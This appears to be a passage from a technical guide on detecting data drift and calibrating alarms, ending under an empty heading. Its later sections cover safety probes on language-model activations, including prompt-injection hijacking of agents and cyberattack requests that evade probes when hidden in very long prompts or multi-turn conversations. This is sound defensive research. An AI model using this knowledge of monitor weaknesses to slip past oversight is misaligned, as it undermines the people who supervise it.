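The table shows what escapes each kind of reference when the current window slides forward one case at a time.

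| Reference | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| Sliding, as long as the current window | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| Fixed | Any pattern that repeats once per window length and has the same average as the reference |
| Growing | Any changes within the initial reference, if the data then stay constant at its average |

The situation in the last row could easily occur by accident. Suppose wallet payments make up 2% of transactions in the first half of the reference month, 8% in the second half, and 5% from then on. The reference average is also 5%, so comparing later data with either a fixed or a growing reference doesn't reveal the change. An owner should therefore test the reference period itself for drift before using it.

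Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer built such streams from simple artificial data, each 1,000 cases long, and ran MMD tests on them with a current window of 100 cases. For a stream that repeated every 100 cases, they recorded the smallest p-value in each of 500 runs. 80% of these values lay between 0.27 and 0.39 with a sliding reference, and between 0.28 and 0.63 with a fixed reference of 100 cases, far too high to raise an alarm. Lengthening the fixed reference to 150 cases lowered the p-values to 0.00, because 150 cases cannot contain equal shares of the two distributions.

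Combining detectors with different window lengths can therefore help, since a pattern goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. If one detector uses sliding windows of 100 cases and another uses windows of 150, the only patterns both miss are those that repeat every 50 cases. Testing whether the data depend on time within a single window avoids the problem altogether.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Hinder and colleagues cite theoretical work in their survey suggesting that changes rarely average out in this way. The constructed streams in the later paper may also be numerically unstable, according to that paper. The most likely natural cause is a daily or weekly cycle, which the owner often wants to ignore anyway.

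### Seasonal references

An owner can keep a detector from flagging a harmless cycle by matching the window length to that cycle. Hinder and colleagues tried this on pressure readings from a water network to find leaks. Water demand varies with the time of day and the day of the week. The detector flagged weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly flagged the leak when they were one week long.

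The same approach works for payments. If wallets make up 5% of transactions on weekdays and 12% at weekends, comparing Saturday with Friday will raise an alarm every week. If traffic is the same every day, the share over any seven consecutive days is 7%, so comparing whole weeks raises no alarm.

Averaging over the week also dilutes real changes. If the Saturday share jumps from 12% to 19%, the weekly share rises only from 7% to 8%. A *seasonal reference*, which compares this Saturday with earlier Saturdays, would show the full jump, but it has only a seventh of the data. For a yearly cycle, the owner can compare this December with last December, but this requires more than a year of history, and the difference would combine any change in the holiday season with a year of slow drift.

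### Testing every day

A threshold that suits a single comparison is too low for a monitor that runs every day. If nothing changes and the owner runs one test a day at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is about 18 a year (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap, since any test repeated this way will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model remains stable. According to *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020), many published drift detectors were shown to work using repeated tests of this kind.

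Daily tests against the same fixed reference aren't independent, so false alarms cluster. Suppose each test compares the mean of one day's cases with the mean of an equally large reference. The chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is only about 51%, but there are still 18 false alarms a year on average. If the reference mean happens to be two standard errors too high, the test will raise a false alarm on 22% of days, or about 80 times a year. A larger reference reduces this risk.

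The Bonferroni correction works across days as well as features. For a year of daily tests, each test needs a p-value below 5%/365, or 0.014%. With 1,000 cases in each window, the KS threshold rises from 0.061 to 0.098. This modest increase cuts the chance of any false alarm that year to 5%. But the correction needs an end date, and most monitors run indefinitely.

### Choosing an average run length

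Owners who can tolerate occasional false alarms can choose how often they should happen. The *average run length*, which Page used to rate control charts, is the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed. Independent daily tests at the 5% level produce a false alarm every 20 days on average, and tests at the 1/365 (0.27%) level produce one a year.

With most detectors, the owner has to find the right threshold by simulation. *gridcp* (2026), which describes a Python library for detecting changes, uses this procedure:

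1. Choose the average run length, for example 1,000 cases.
2. Simulate many streams of that length with no change in them. The paper's example uses 20,000.
3. Record the highest value that the detector's statistic reaches in each stream.
4. Set the threshold so that 37% of the streams stay below it.

The waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeds its average is about 1/e, or 37%. An average run length of one year therefore leaves about a 63% chance of a false alarm in the first year.

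Thresholds set with approximate formulas can miss the target false alarm rate. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) found that on one set of artificial data, a common detector's false alarm rate was about 30% above the target at one setting and 30% below it at another. The paper's own detector was better calibrated and detected changes just as well.

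### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Some tests, including the one for harmful shift in the previous section, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the owner checks. The running score in such a test is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, no bet is profitable on average, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A test with a 5% limit therefore raises the alarm at 20. Mathematicians call such a wealth process a *supermartingale*, or a *martingale* if every bet is exactly fair.

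Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, apply this to unlabelled scores, such as a classifier's uncertainty. The monitor finds the rank p of each new score within a fixed reference, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In a simplified version, it then multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p − 1/2)

where η is the size of the bet. With η = 1, a score at the 90th percentile multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one at the 10th percentile multiplies it by 0.6. If scores have not changed, their ranks average 1/2 and the bet is fair. If they rise by one standard deviation, the average rank is 0.76, and the wealth grows from 1 to 20 in about 15 cases.

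The real version applies a small penalty to each bet, because a finite reference set only approximates the true distribution. With 1,000 reference cases, a simple version of the penalty at 95% confidence cancels any change in average rank smaller than 0.043. The monitor therefore can't reliably detect a shift smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations, however long it runs. With 100 reference cases, the limit is about half a standard deviation.

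As with the earlier test, a long quiet period slows detection. With η = 1, the wealth typically shrinks by about 4.5% per quiet case, so after 1,000 quiet cases it would take more than 200 shifted cases just to bring the wealth back to 1.

Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one starting at each new case. The gambler who starts just after the shift has a tiny stake but has lost none of it. After 4,000 quiet cases, that gambler must multiply the stake by about 8 million instead of 20. Since wealth grows by multiplication, this takes only about five times as many cases.

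In one test, Liu and colleagues showed an image classifier 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, their monitor took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for an earlier betting monitor. Both kept false alarms below 5%. Liu and colleagues also proved that if the total chance of a false alarm must stay below a limit forever, the detection delay has to grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change. CUSUM avoids this growth because it allows an occasional false alarm.

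The choice between CUSUM and a method with a lasting guarantee against false alarms depends on how much disruption an alarm causes. A fraud team that spends an hour on each alarm can easily handle one false alarm a year, and CUSUM will respond faster. The guarantee matters more when an alarm takes a model out of service.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports that only a small fraction of runs of rank-based betting tests detected a simulated label shift that cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Farran's betting monitor, which checks a model's predicted probabilities, detected changes about as well as the best alternatives but was much slower when the drift affected only part of the inputs.

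*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies a betting test to language models that grade other models' answers. Companies use these judges to track the quality of their products, but a judge's developer can update it without notice. The monitor keeps 200 answers with human ratings. At every fifth step, the current judge rescores one of them, and the test bets on a change in the gap between the judge's rating and the human one. The answers and human ratings never change, so a shift in the gap must come from the judge.

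For each of two data sets, Li ran each test on 60 streams with no change. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% and 67% of the streams, and the betting test did so on 3%. The z-test had no correction for repetition, so a Page-Hinkley test with a threshold set by simulation is a fairer comparison. Its false-alarm rates were 8% and 3%. But when Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, Page-Hinkley detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs, against 97% and 83% for the betting test. Page-Hinkley might do better with a smaller allowance for minor changes. The betting test wasn't fast, with a median delay on the first data set of 498 steps, or about 100 repeated scores.

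### From probe scores to alarms

False alarms also accumulate when a probe reads a model's activations many times during one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied this for agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. If a probe gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless readings, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Readings from the same task usually resemble each other, which lowers these figures. Depending on how the readings are related, the chance for ten readings can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the rate per task can't be calculated from the rate per reading alone.

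The remedy is to set the threshold using whole tasks. Gao's procedure is as follows:

1. Decide what counts as one task, and collect independent harmless tasks that played no part in training the probe.
2. Record the highest score in each task.
3. Sort these scores and choose one near the top as the threshold. More tasks allow a lower choice.
4. Raise an alarm only when a new score is above the threshold.

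It takes at least 59 harmless tasks to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. If more than 5% of harmless tasks scored above the threshold, the chance that 59 in a row would all score at or below it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 tasks, the figure is 5.1%, just over the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The same calculation gives 29 tasks for a 10% limit and 299 for the 1% limit that Shire and Kim describe as usual.

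With only 59 tasks, the threshold has to be the highest score. The expected false-alarm rate is then 1 in 60, well below the limit, so the probe catches fewer harmful cases than it could at the limit. With 100 tasks, the owner can use the second-highest score, and with 372, the twelfth-highest.

*E-valuator* (2025) also sets its threshold on the highest score in each complete run of an agent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a betting version that works for runs of any length. For a 5% limit, it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Setting the threshold from past runs gives a weaker guarantee but can detect substantially more.

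Gao tested probes in four settings. The first probe detected high-stakes requests, and the second predicted whether a model would refuse a request. The third predicted whether an agent would obey hidden instructions in a tool's output that were meant to hijack it, using the AgentDojo benchmark. The fourth predicted whether an agent would fail at a task in business software. Gao planned the last two tests in advance, but had already seen earlier results on the benchmarks used for the first two. The table shows the false alarms and detections at thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5% and 10%.

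| What the probe predicts | AUROC | False alarms / detections, 5% limit | False alarms / detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.94 | 1% / 50% | 2% / 65% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 2% / 72% | 9% / 78% |
| Hijacked agent, last token | 0.80 | 0% / 5% | 19% / 53% |
| Hijacked agent, average over the request | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| Failed task | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

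In the fourth row, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions. This can happen because AUROC depends on all the harmless cases, while a strict threshold depends only on the few with the highest scores. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful one, and the other 92% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases is above every harmful score.

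Thirty-eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true detection rate could be as high as 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the evidence was insufficient by the study's own rules. The test was also strict, because the agent attempted each case ten times and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the probe. The AUROC, by contrast, came from single attempts. Gao shows the effect of the number of attempts with a monitor that reads text instead of activations. At the 5% limit, it caught 36% of harmful cases with one attempt per case, 19% with three and 5% with ten, though the set of cases also changed.

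The last setting had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. A probe without a threshold never raises an alarm, so its lack of false alarms is not evidence that it works.

Probes may still be useful. On high-stakes requests at the 5% limit, the text monitor caught 38% of cases, the probe 50%, and a combination of the two 64%. On refusals, the text monitor caught 61%, while the probe and the combination each caught 72%. No monitor reached the 80% that Gao had required at both limits.

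The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and a model update can break that assumption too. In the AgentDojo test, the last-token probe gave false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases at the 10% limit. If the two sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. False alarms can also be concentrated in certain tasks. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks that used the messaging service Slack.

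Owners should therefore compare probes by their detection rates at the intended false-alarm limit, not by their AUROCs. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but detections at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 9% to 7%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut detections from 72% to 57%. Gao had seen the test results before trying either.

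## Checking a detector before relying on it

A detector with a carefully chosen threshold can still fail on a particular stream, because the data may not meet the assumptions behind the threshold's formula. The owner can check for this before deployment by running the detector first on data with no change, and then on data to which the owner has added a change.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the detector's windows, threshold and other settings, and leave them alone during the test.
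2. Run the detector on data from a stable period and count the alarms. Do this once with the cases in their original order and once with the cases shuffled.
3. Insert changes into fresh copies of the same data at random times. Vary the kind of change, its size, its speed and the part of the data it affects.
4. Count how many changes the detector finds within a set time limit, and record the delay for each.
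5. Put some trivial rules through the same test, such as raising an alarm every day, raising alarms at random, or retraining on a schedule.

Shuffling removes every dependence on time, including daily and weekly cycles. If a detector raises few alarms on the shuffled data but many on the original, cycles or runs of similar cases are probably causing them. Using reference data from the same point in the cycle may then help more than raising the threshold.

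Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt inserted changes into real data by removing part of the largest class, adding noise to half or all of the cases, and dropping cases with a probability that depended on their features. For the fraud classifier, the owner could also relabel a tenth of wallet payments as fraud, which would create real drift in one region without changing the inputs. Some of the inserted changes should be harmless, so that the owner learns how often such changes set off the detector.

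The test needs enough inserted changes to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a detector finds 16 of 20 changes, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%.

Detections and false alarms need separate scores, because a combined score can favor a detector that always raises an alarm. For each data set, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt measured the share of correct decisions across ten kinds of shift and one condition without a shift. Always raising an alarm would be right 91% of the time, while their best detector reached 83% with 2,000 cases.

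Random alarms can also look like detections. Suppose a detector raises 12 alarms at random in 100,000 cases, and the tester counts any alarm in the 5,000 cases after a change as a success. The detector will succeed 46% of the time by chance. A detection rate therefore means little until the tester compares it with the rate that random alarms would achieve at the same frequency.

Average delay has a similar problem. Komorniczak (2026) notes in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* that the usual measure, mean time to detection, covers only the changes a detector finds. A detector that finds only the most obvious changes can therefore look fast. It is safer to report the median delay over all inserted changes, counting each miss as longer than the time limit.

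A good first test also includes one enormous change, to check that the software works. DDM's input should be 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer. If the owner swaps them, DDM raises an alarm when the classifier improves but not when it gets worse. This mistake is easy to make. Pham and colleagues define the values correctly in an equation but reverse them in their pseudocode.

### What controlled experiments found

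The survey by Hinder and colleagues includes a standardised comparison of detectors that use no labels. Each artificial stream had 750 cases and usually five features, two of which drifted abruptly at a random point between case 100 and case 650. The researchers cut the streams into overlapping chunks of 150 or 250 cases and used AUROC to measure how well each detector separated chunks with a change from chunks without one. They ran every setting 500 times.

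In one data set, the cases shifted, so the distribution of each drifting feature changed. In the other two data sets, only the relationship between two features changed. As expected, KS tests on each feature separately did little better than chance on these two data sets.

Adding irrelevant features made every detector worse, but in different ways. The real change became harder to detect with MMD, though results on unchanged data stayed the same. KS tests showed the real change as clearly as before but increasingly indicated drift in unchanged data. Hinder and colleagues advise against testing feature by feature when the data have many dimensions and false alarms have serious consequences.

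KS, MMD and the classifier two-sample test also did much better when the change fell exactly on the boundary between the two windows. A tester who always inserts changes there will overestimate the detector's performance, which is why step 3 is to insert them at random times.

The detector *ShapeDD* is designed to find that boundary. It slides two adjacent windows along the stream and computes the MMD between them at each point. As a single abrupt change passes through the windows, the MMD rises and falls in a pattern that depends only on the window length. ShapeDD looks for this pattern and runs the full test only at the likely change points. It detected small changes much better than plain MMD, although both use the same statistic. It assumes that changes are abrupt and far apart, and all the detectors performed poorly when there were several changes.

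No setting was best in every test. The classifier two-sample test with logistic regression beat the random forest version when the cases shifted in one direction, but it performed close to chance when only the relationship between features changed, because a linear model can't represent that difference. An owner who knows which changes are likely should test detectors on those changes and give less weight to an overall ranking. The AUROCs are an upper limit on what a detector would achieve with a fixed threshold.

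### Changes that affect only part of the data

Aguiar and Cano tested nine detectors that track a classifier's errors. Their benchmark contains 2,760 artificial streams, each with about 100,000 cases and at most one change. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning as cases arrive. The table shows six of the detectors. HDDM is a variant of DDM whose threshold comes from the same kind of bound as ADWIN's, and EWMA is the moving-average detector of Ross and colleagues.

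| Detector | False alarms per unchanged stream | Changes detected | Alarms that were right | Average delay (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 2.7 | 5% | 1.8% | 2,168 |
| ADWIN | 3.8 | 35% | 7.4% | 2,192 |
| Page-Hinkley | 12.5 | 72% | 5.2% | 1,867 |
| HDDM | 42 | 77% | 1.7% | 1,271 |
| EWMA | 905 | 36% | 0.03% | 235 |
| EDDM | 62,914 | 95% | 0.00% | 15 |

EDDM has the shortest delay and one of the highest detection rates, but only because it raised an alarm in more than half of all cases. Page-Hinkley looks much better, but its figures work out to about 14 alarms on a stream with a change and 12.5 on a stream without one, so some of its detections were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a change.

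DDM's 5% is surprisingly low. This may be because the paper's formula records a correct answer as 1 and an error as 0. If the experiments did the same, DDM was detecting improvements in accuracy. The formula may only be a misprint, but until someone checks, the result is weak evidence against DDM.

Aguiar and Cano also compared changes by how much of the data they affected. ADWIN detected 22% of changes to part of one class, 30% of changes to part of several classes, 39% of changes to the whole of one class, and 43% of changes to the whole of several. Page-Hinkley detected 64%, 71%, 76% and 76%, respectively. Slow changes were harder to detect than sudden ones. ADWIN detected the change 21% of the time when a whole class gradually moved to a new region, compared with more than half the time when a new class appeared.

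Both detectors had the most trouble when the data had only two classes and part of one class changed. The fraud classifier's data changes this way when thieves disguise one type of purchase, and the harmful-request probe's data does when people find a new way to phrase one type of request. Testing a detector by changing all the data at once shows little about how well it would work in either case.

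Accuracy also depended on the response to an alarm. With no detector, the Hoeffding tree was right 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the type of change. Replacing the whole tree whenever ADWIN raised an alarm cut accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points, because most alarms were false and each replacement discarded what the tree had learned. Running a detector on each branch and replacing only the branches that had got worse raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

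### Real streams with known change dates

Artificial streams may be easier or harder for a detector than real ones, so some researchers look for real streams with a change at a known time. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) uses two. One contains electricity prices from New South Wales, where the market opened to trade with neighbouring regions on 2 May 1997. The other contains airline delays, with a change from weekday to weekend flights.

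The researchers first ran the detectors on artificial streams. With balanced classes, ADWIN detected every abrupt change in the first batch that contained it and raised no false alarms, whichever of five classifiers it monitored. When one class was twice as common as the other, it still raised no false alarms, but its alarms were usually late by about 80% of the test period.

Detectors that compare input distributions did worse, and many missed most changes in simulated loan data. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that the encoding of categories caused the misses. Another possible cause is that the loan generator creates drift by switching the rule that assigns labels. If the inputs stay the same, no detector can find such a change without labels.

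On the real streams, the study covered 41 combinations of a detector with a classifier, a distance measure or a statistical test. On the electricity data, nine combinations flagged the right week and nothing before it. Another 31 flagged the right week and every week before it, and one flagged nothing. On the airline data, no combination was perfect, and 35 raised an alarm on every day before the change. ADWIN with a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probability model) did best, with a false alarm on one of those days. Most combinations therefore did no better than a rule that always raises an alarm.

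However, this is a very small test. The airline data had only two days that counted as unchanged, and the electricity data had about two such weeks. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been right. The detectors compared a Wednesday with reference data from a Monday and a Tuesday, and weeks in April with nearly a year of earlier data. Real differences between weekdays or seasons could have triggered the alarms.

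The electricity change was also unusually easy to detect. Three features had been constant until that date and then began to vary, so a simple rule that raises an alarm when a constant feature starts to vary would have found it at once.

### Accuracy as a test of detection

Few real streams have known change dates, so researchers often judge a detector indirectly. They replace or retrain a classifier whenever the detector raises an alarm, and treat high accuracy as a sign that the alarms were right. Albert Bifet, one of the designers of ADWIN, argued against this practice in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), showing that a "detector" that doesn't look for changes can also raise a classifier's accuracy. According to Komorniczak, rebuilding the classifier after a fixed number of cases beat every real detector in Bifet's study.

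Bifet's explanation is temporal dependence, meaning neighbouring cases tend to have the same label. If electricity prices are rising now, they will probably still be rising at the next reading. A classifier fitted to the last few dozen cases will do well for that reason alone, so any rule that resets it often will look good.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give figures for this effect in *The Window Dilemma*. They tested many combinations of classifiers and detectors on 11 real or partly real streams. For three of these streams, the table shows the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier and of a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label.

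| Method | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% |
| Naive Bayes, no resets | 76.3% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| Reset when DDM raises an alarm | 82.4% | 79.3% | 61.2% |
| Reset when ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3% | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| Reset every 60 cases | 86.3% | 81.5% | 54.2% |

On the electricity data, resetting on a schedule adds ten points of accuracy, whereas DDM appears to add six. Repeating the last label also beats DDM. On the forest data, which describe types of tree cover, repeating the last label beats every method in the study. Neither dataset can be used to show that DDM or ADWIN found real changes.

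Schedules can also fail. On the insect data, both detectors did much better than the schedule. Knowing the last label hardly helps predict the next one in that data, and 60 cases are probably too few to learn six classes from 33 features. A fair comparison should therefore try several schedules, including ones that leave enough data to train on.

Komorniczak tested the link between classifier accuracy and detection quality using a "detector" that raised alarms at random. In the main experiment, Komorniczak used 500 artificial streams with 3 to 25 changes each and rebuilt the classifier after each alarm. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms and alarms further from the true changes. This makes sense, since more frequent alarms catch more changes by luck and keep the classifier up to date. For two of the seven stream generators in a later experiment,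 accuracy was almost unrelated to detection quality because the changes hardly affected the classifier.

Comparisons of detectors that need no labels face the same problem. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten detectors and tested seven on 11 real streams, leaving out three that ran too slowly or depended on chance. One of the best was D3, a classifier two-sample test on sliding windows. Gower-Winter and colleagues, whose own tests also favored D3, point out that detectors in this benchmark tended to do better when they raised more alarms, up to a point. Across the 11 streams, naive Bayes had a median rank of 9 with the best version of D3, 12 with scheduled resets, 14 with DDM and 16 with ADWIN, where a lower rank is better. D3 may have an advantage over a schedule, but the ranks don't show whether its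 alarms matched real changes.

### Is detection worth the trouble?

Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and call drift detection ill-posed. They argue that a detector has only the windows of data someone chose, and that the owner usually can't verify whether the process behind the data changed. Better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that it did, since retraining can help for other reasons.

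Plain retraining was hard to beat in a comparison of two random forests retrained on a schedule with two forests designed for streams, one of which had built-in drift detection. When all four could update only at the same intervals, the most accurate model on every stream was one of the scheduled forests. The scheduled forest that kept all past data beat the forest with drift detection on 8 of the 11 streams. Discarding old data often lowered accuracy, even in streams that drift.

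These results are a good reason to try scheduled retraining first when labels are cheap and prompt, but they are less relevant when labels are late or missing. The main tests supplied each label right after the prediction, and that made a large difference. When the forest model with drift detection could update only every 5,000 cases, its accuracy on the forest dataset fell from 89% to 70%. A fraud team that waits a week for labels can't retrain on this morning's fraud, and scheduled retraining doesn't help a probe if nobody labels its new cases.

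Hinder and colleagues distinguish monitoring to keep a model accurate from monitoring to detect changes in the system it models. A water company that wants to find a leak needs an alarm, and a model that adapts to the lower pressure would hide the problem. Hinder and colleagues therefore advise against using a model's loss to look for unusual events in a system, since a change can matter without affecting the loss. An owner concerned only with wrong predictions should instead watch the errors whenever labels are available.

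Verification is also a less serious problem than it sounds. An owner usually needs to know only whether the model now makes more mistakes than before, which they can check with a random sample of recent labels. They rarely need to know exactly when the underlying distribution changed. Inserting changes into real data also provides known dates, although these changes may not resemble the ones that eventually occur.

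Gower-Winter and colleagues still see some value in detection, but they want detectors to report where and how the data changed, as well as when. This would help with the problem Aguiar and Cano found, since an owner who knows that only wallet payments have changed can leave the rest of the model alone.

### From benchmark scores to daily work

Small differences in false-alarm rates on a benchmark can mean a lot of work in production. The fraud classifier handles 100,000 transactions a day, about as many cases as one of Aguiar and Cano's streams. At the same false-alarm rates, ADWIN would raise about four false alarms a day, Page-Hinkley about 12 and HDDM about 42. If each takes an hour to investigate, Page-Hinkley's would take up more than one person's working day. The team should decide how many alarms it can investigate and rule out any detector that would raise more than that before comparing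 detection rates.

In the Ericsson study, engineers using ECHO on the company's network data would have had to investigate about seven alarms for each real one. Pham and colleagues also describe practical problems that benchmark scores don't measure. Methods that request labels needed them for 5% of the data on average, and in some cases for all of it. The requests came one at a time and without warning, while experts preferred to label several cases in one sitting, at a time that suited them. Some detectors worked only with a specific type of classifier, and teams were reluctant to give up models they had already tuned. CDSeer therefore works with any classifier and requests labels at predictable intervals.

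An owner can check for such problems by running the detector on live data for a few weeks before anyone has to act on its alarms. Someone should still investigate every alarm during the trial and note how long each investigation takes. They should also label a random sample of cases from periods without alarms, because investigating only the alarms can't show what the detector missed.

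## When new inputs or a long conversation break a probe

A trial on live data covers only the kinds of input that arrive during the trial. A probe that passes can still fail later, when people send much longer prompts or get the model to role-play. This can happen even if the language model's weights stay fixed and the same text still produces the same activations.

### How a change in inputs can look like real drift

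Suppose a probe for harmful requests scores 100 prompts a day at about 0.8. Ninety come from the general public, and 60% of those are harmful. The other ten come from students on a security course, who mostly ask about attacks to prevent them, and 10% of the students' prompts are harmful. That makes 54 + 1 = 55 harmful prompts out of 100. Then the course grows, and its students send 210 prompts a day that score about 0.8. The probe now gives that score to 300 prompts a day, and 54 + 21 = 75 of them, or 25%, are harmful.

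If X is the text of the prompt, this is virtual drift, because the same prompts are harmful as before and only their frequencies have changed. But the probe reduces each prompt to a single score. If X is the score, P(Y|X) has fallen from 55% to 25%, which is real drift. The formula shows where the change comes from:

P(harmful | score) = sum over groups of P(group | score) × P(harmful | score, group)

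The second factor stayed at 60% for the public and 10% for the students. Only the first factor changed.

An owner who labels a sample of high-scoring prompts would find many more false alarms than before. Breaking the sample down by group would show that the old training labels are still correct, but an owner who looked only at the total might conclude that they were out of date. The owner could set a higher threshold for the course's prompts or, if the activations contain enough information to tell the two groups apart, retrain the probe to score them differently.

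### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Missed attacks can increase in the same way, as is well documented for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of which were long prompts. They also set the thresholds on short prompts, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

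The long test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. An *attention probe*, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% of the attacks in short prompts and 88% of those in long ones. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% and 99%, respectively.

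The overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of prompt lengths. If 1% of attacks arrive in long prompts, the attention probe misses about 11% of all attacks. If 20% do, it misses about 26%, even though its miss rate at each length has not changed.

Averaging causes this by diluting the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +3 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. Adding 300 ordinary tokens, about half a page, lowers the average from +3 to zero, so the probe no longer flags the prompt. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9996, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt. A lower threshold for long prompts wouldn't help, because ordinary differences in topic would change the average by far more than 0.0004.

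The attention probe uses a weighted average instead:

score = Σ e^(q·y) × (v·y) / Σ e^(q·y)

Here y is a token's activations after some processing, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its score. The full probe adds up several such averages. If harmful tokens get 100 times the weight of ordinary ones, it takes 30,000 ordinary tokens instead of 300 to bring the example's average down to zero. But with 900,000 ordinary tokens, the average is −0.96 even with this weighting.

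Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results this attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks, though the published error rates don't show how many.

### Replacing the average

The redesigned probes use the highest score anywhere in the prompt instead of averaging the scores across it. The table compares some of them with the older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

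| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest single token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
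| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Using the highest token score prevents dilution, because extra text can't lower that score. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as with daily tests or repeated readings of an agent. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt sets off the probe 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000. A larger version of the single-token probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

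As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe for their later experiments that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, so a single odd token is less likely to set it off. They also searched through about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The best design it found also uses the highest scores and did about as well. However, the search used feedback from some long prompts, so it is weaker evidence that a design can handle lengths nobody tested during development.

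Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the cost. The activations didn't fit in the training machines' memory, so training required repeatedly moving data in and out. A better way of combining token scores achieved most of the improvement with only short training examples.

Even with better handling of length, the preferred probe missed 26% of attacks in which the conversation gradually became harmful. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

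### Referring uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. Their system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those above an upper threshold, and lets the language model decide the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. One combination did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

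Referral catches the probe's mistakes only when their scores fall in the uncertain band. A diluted attack scores well below that band, so it never reaches the language model. MD3, the detector that counts cases near the decision boundary, has the same weakness. An owner should fix the averaging first and then add referral. The language model's verdicts also can't replace a random audit, because they cover only prompts in the uncertain band.

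### Separating dilution from length

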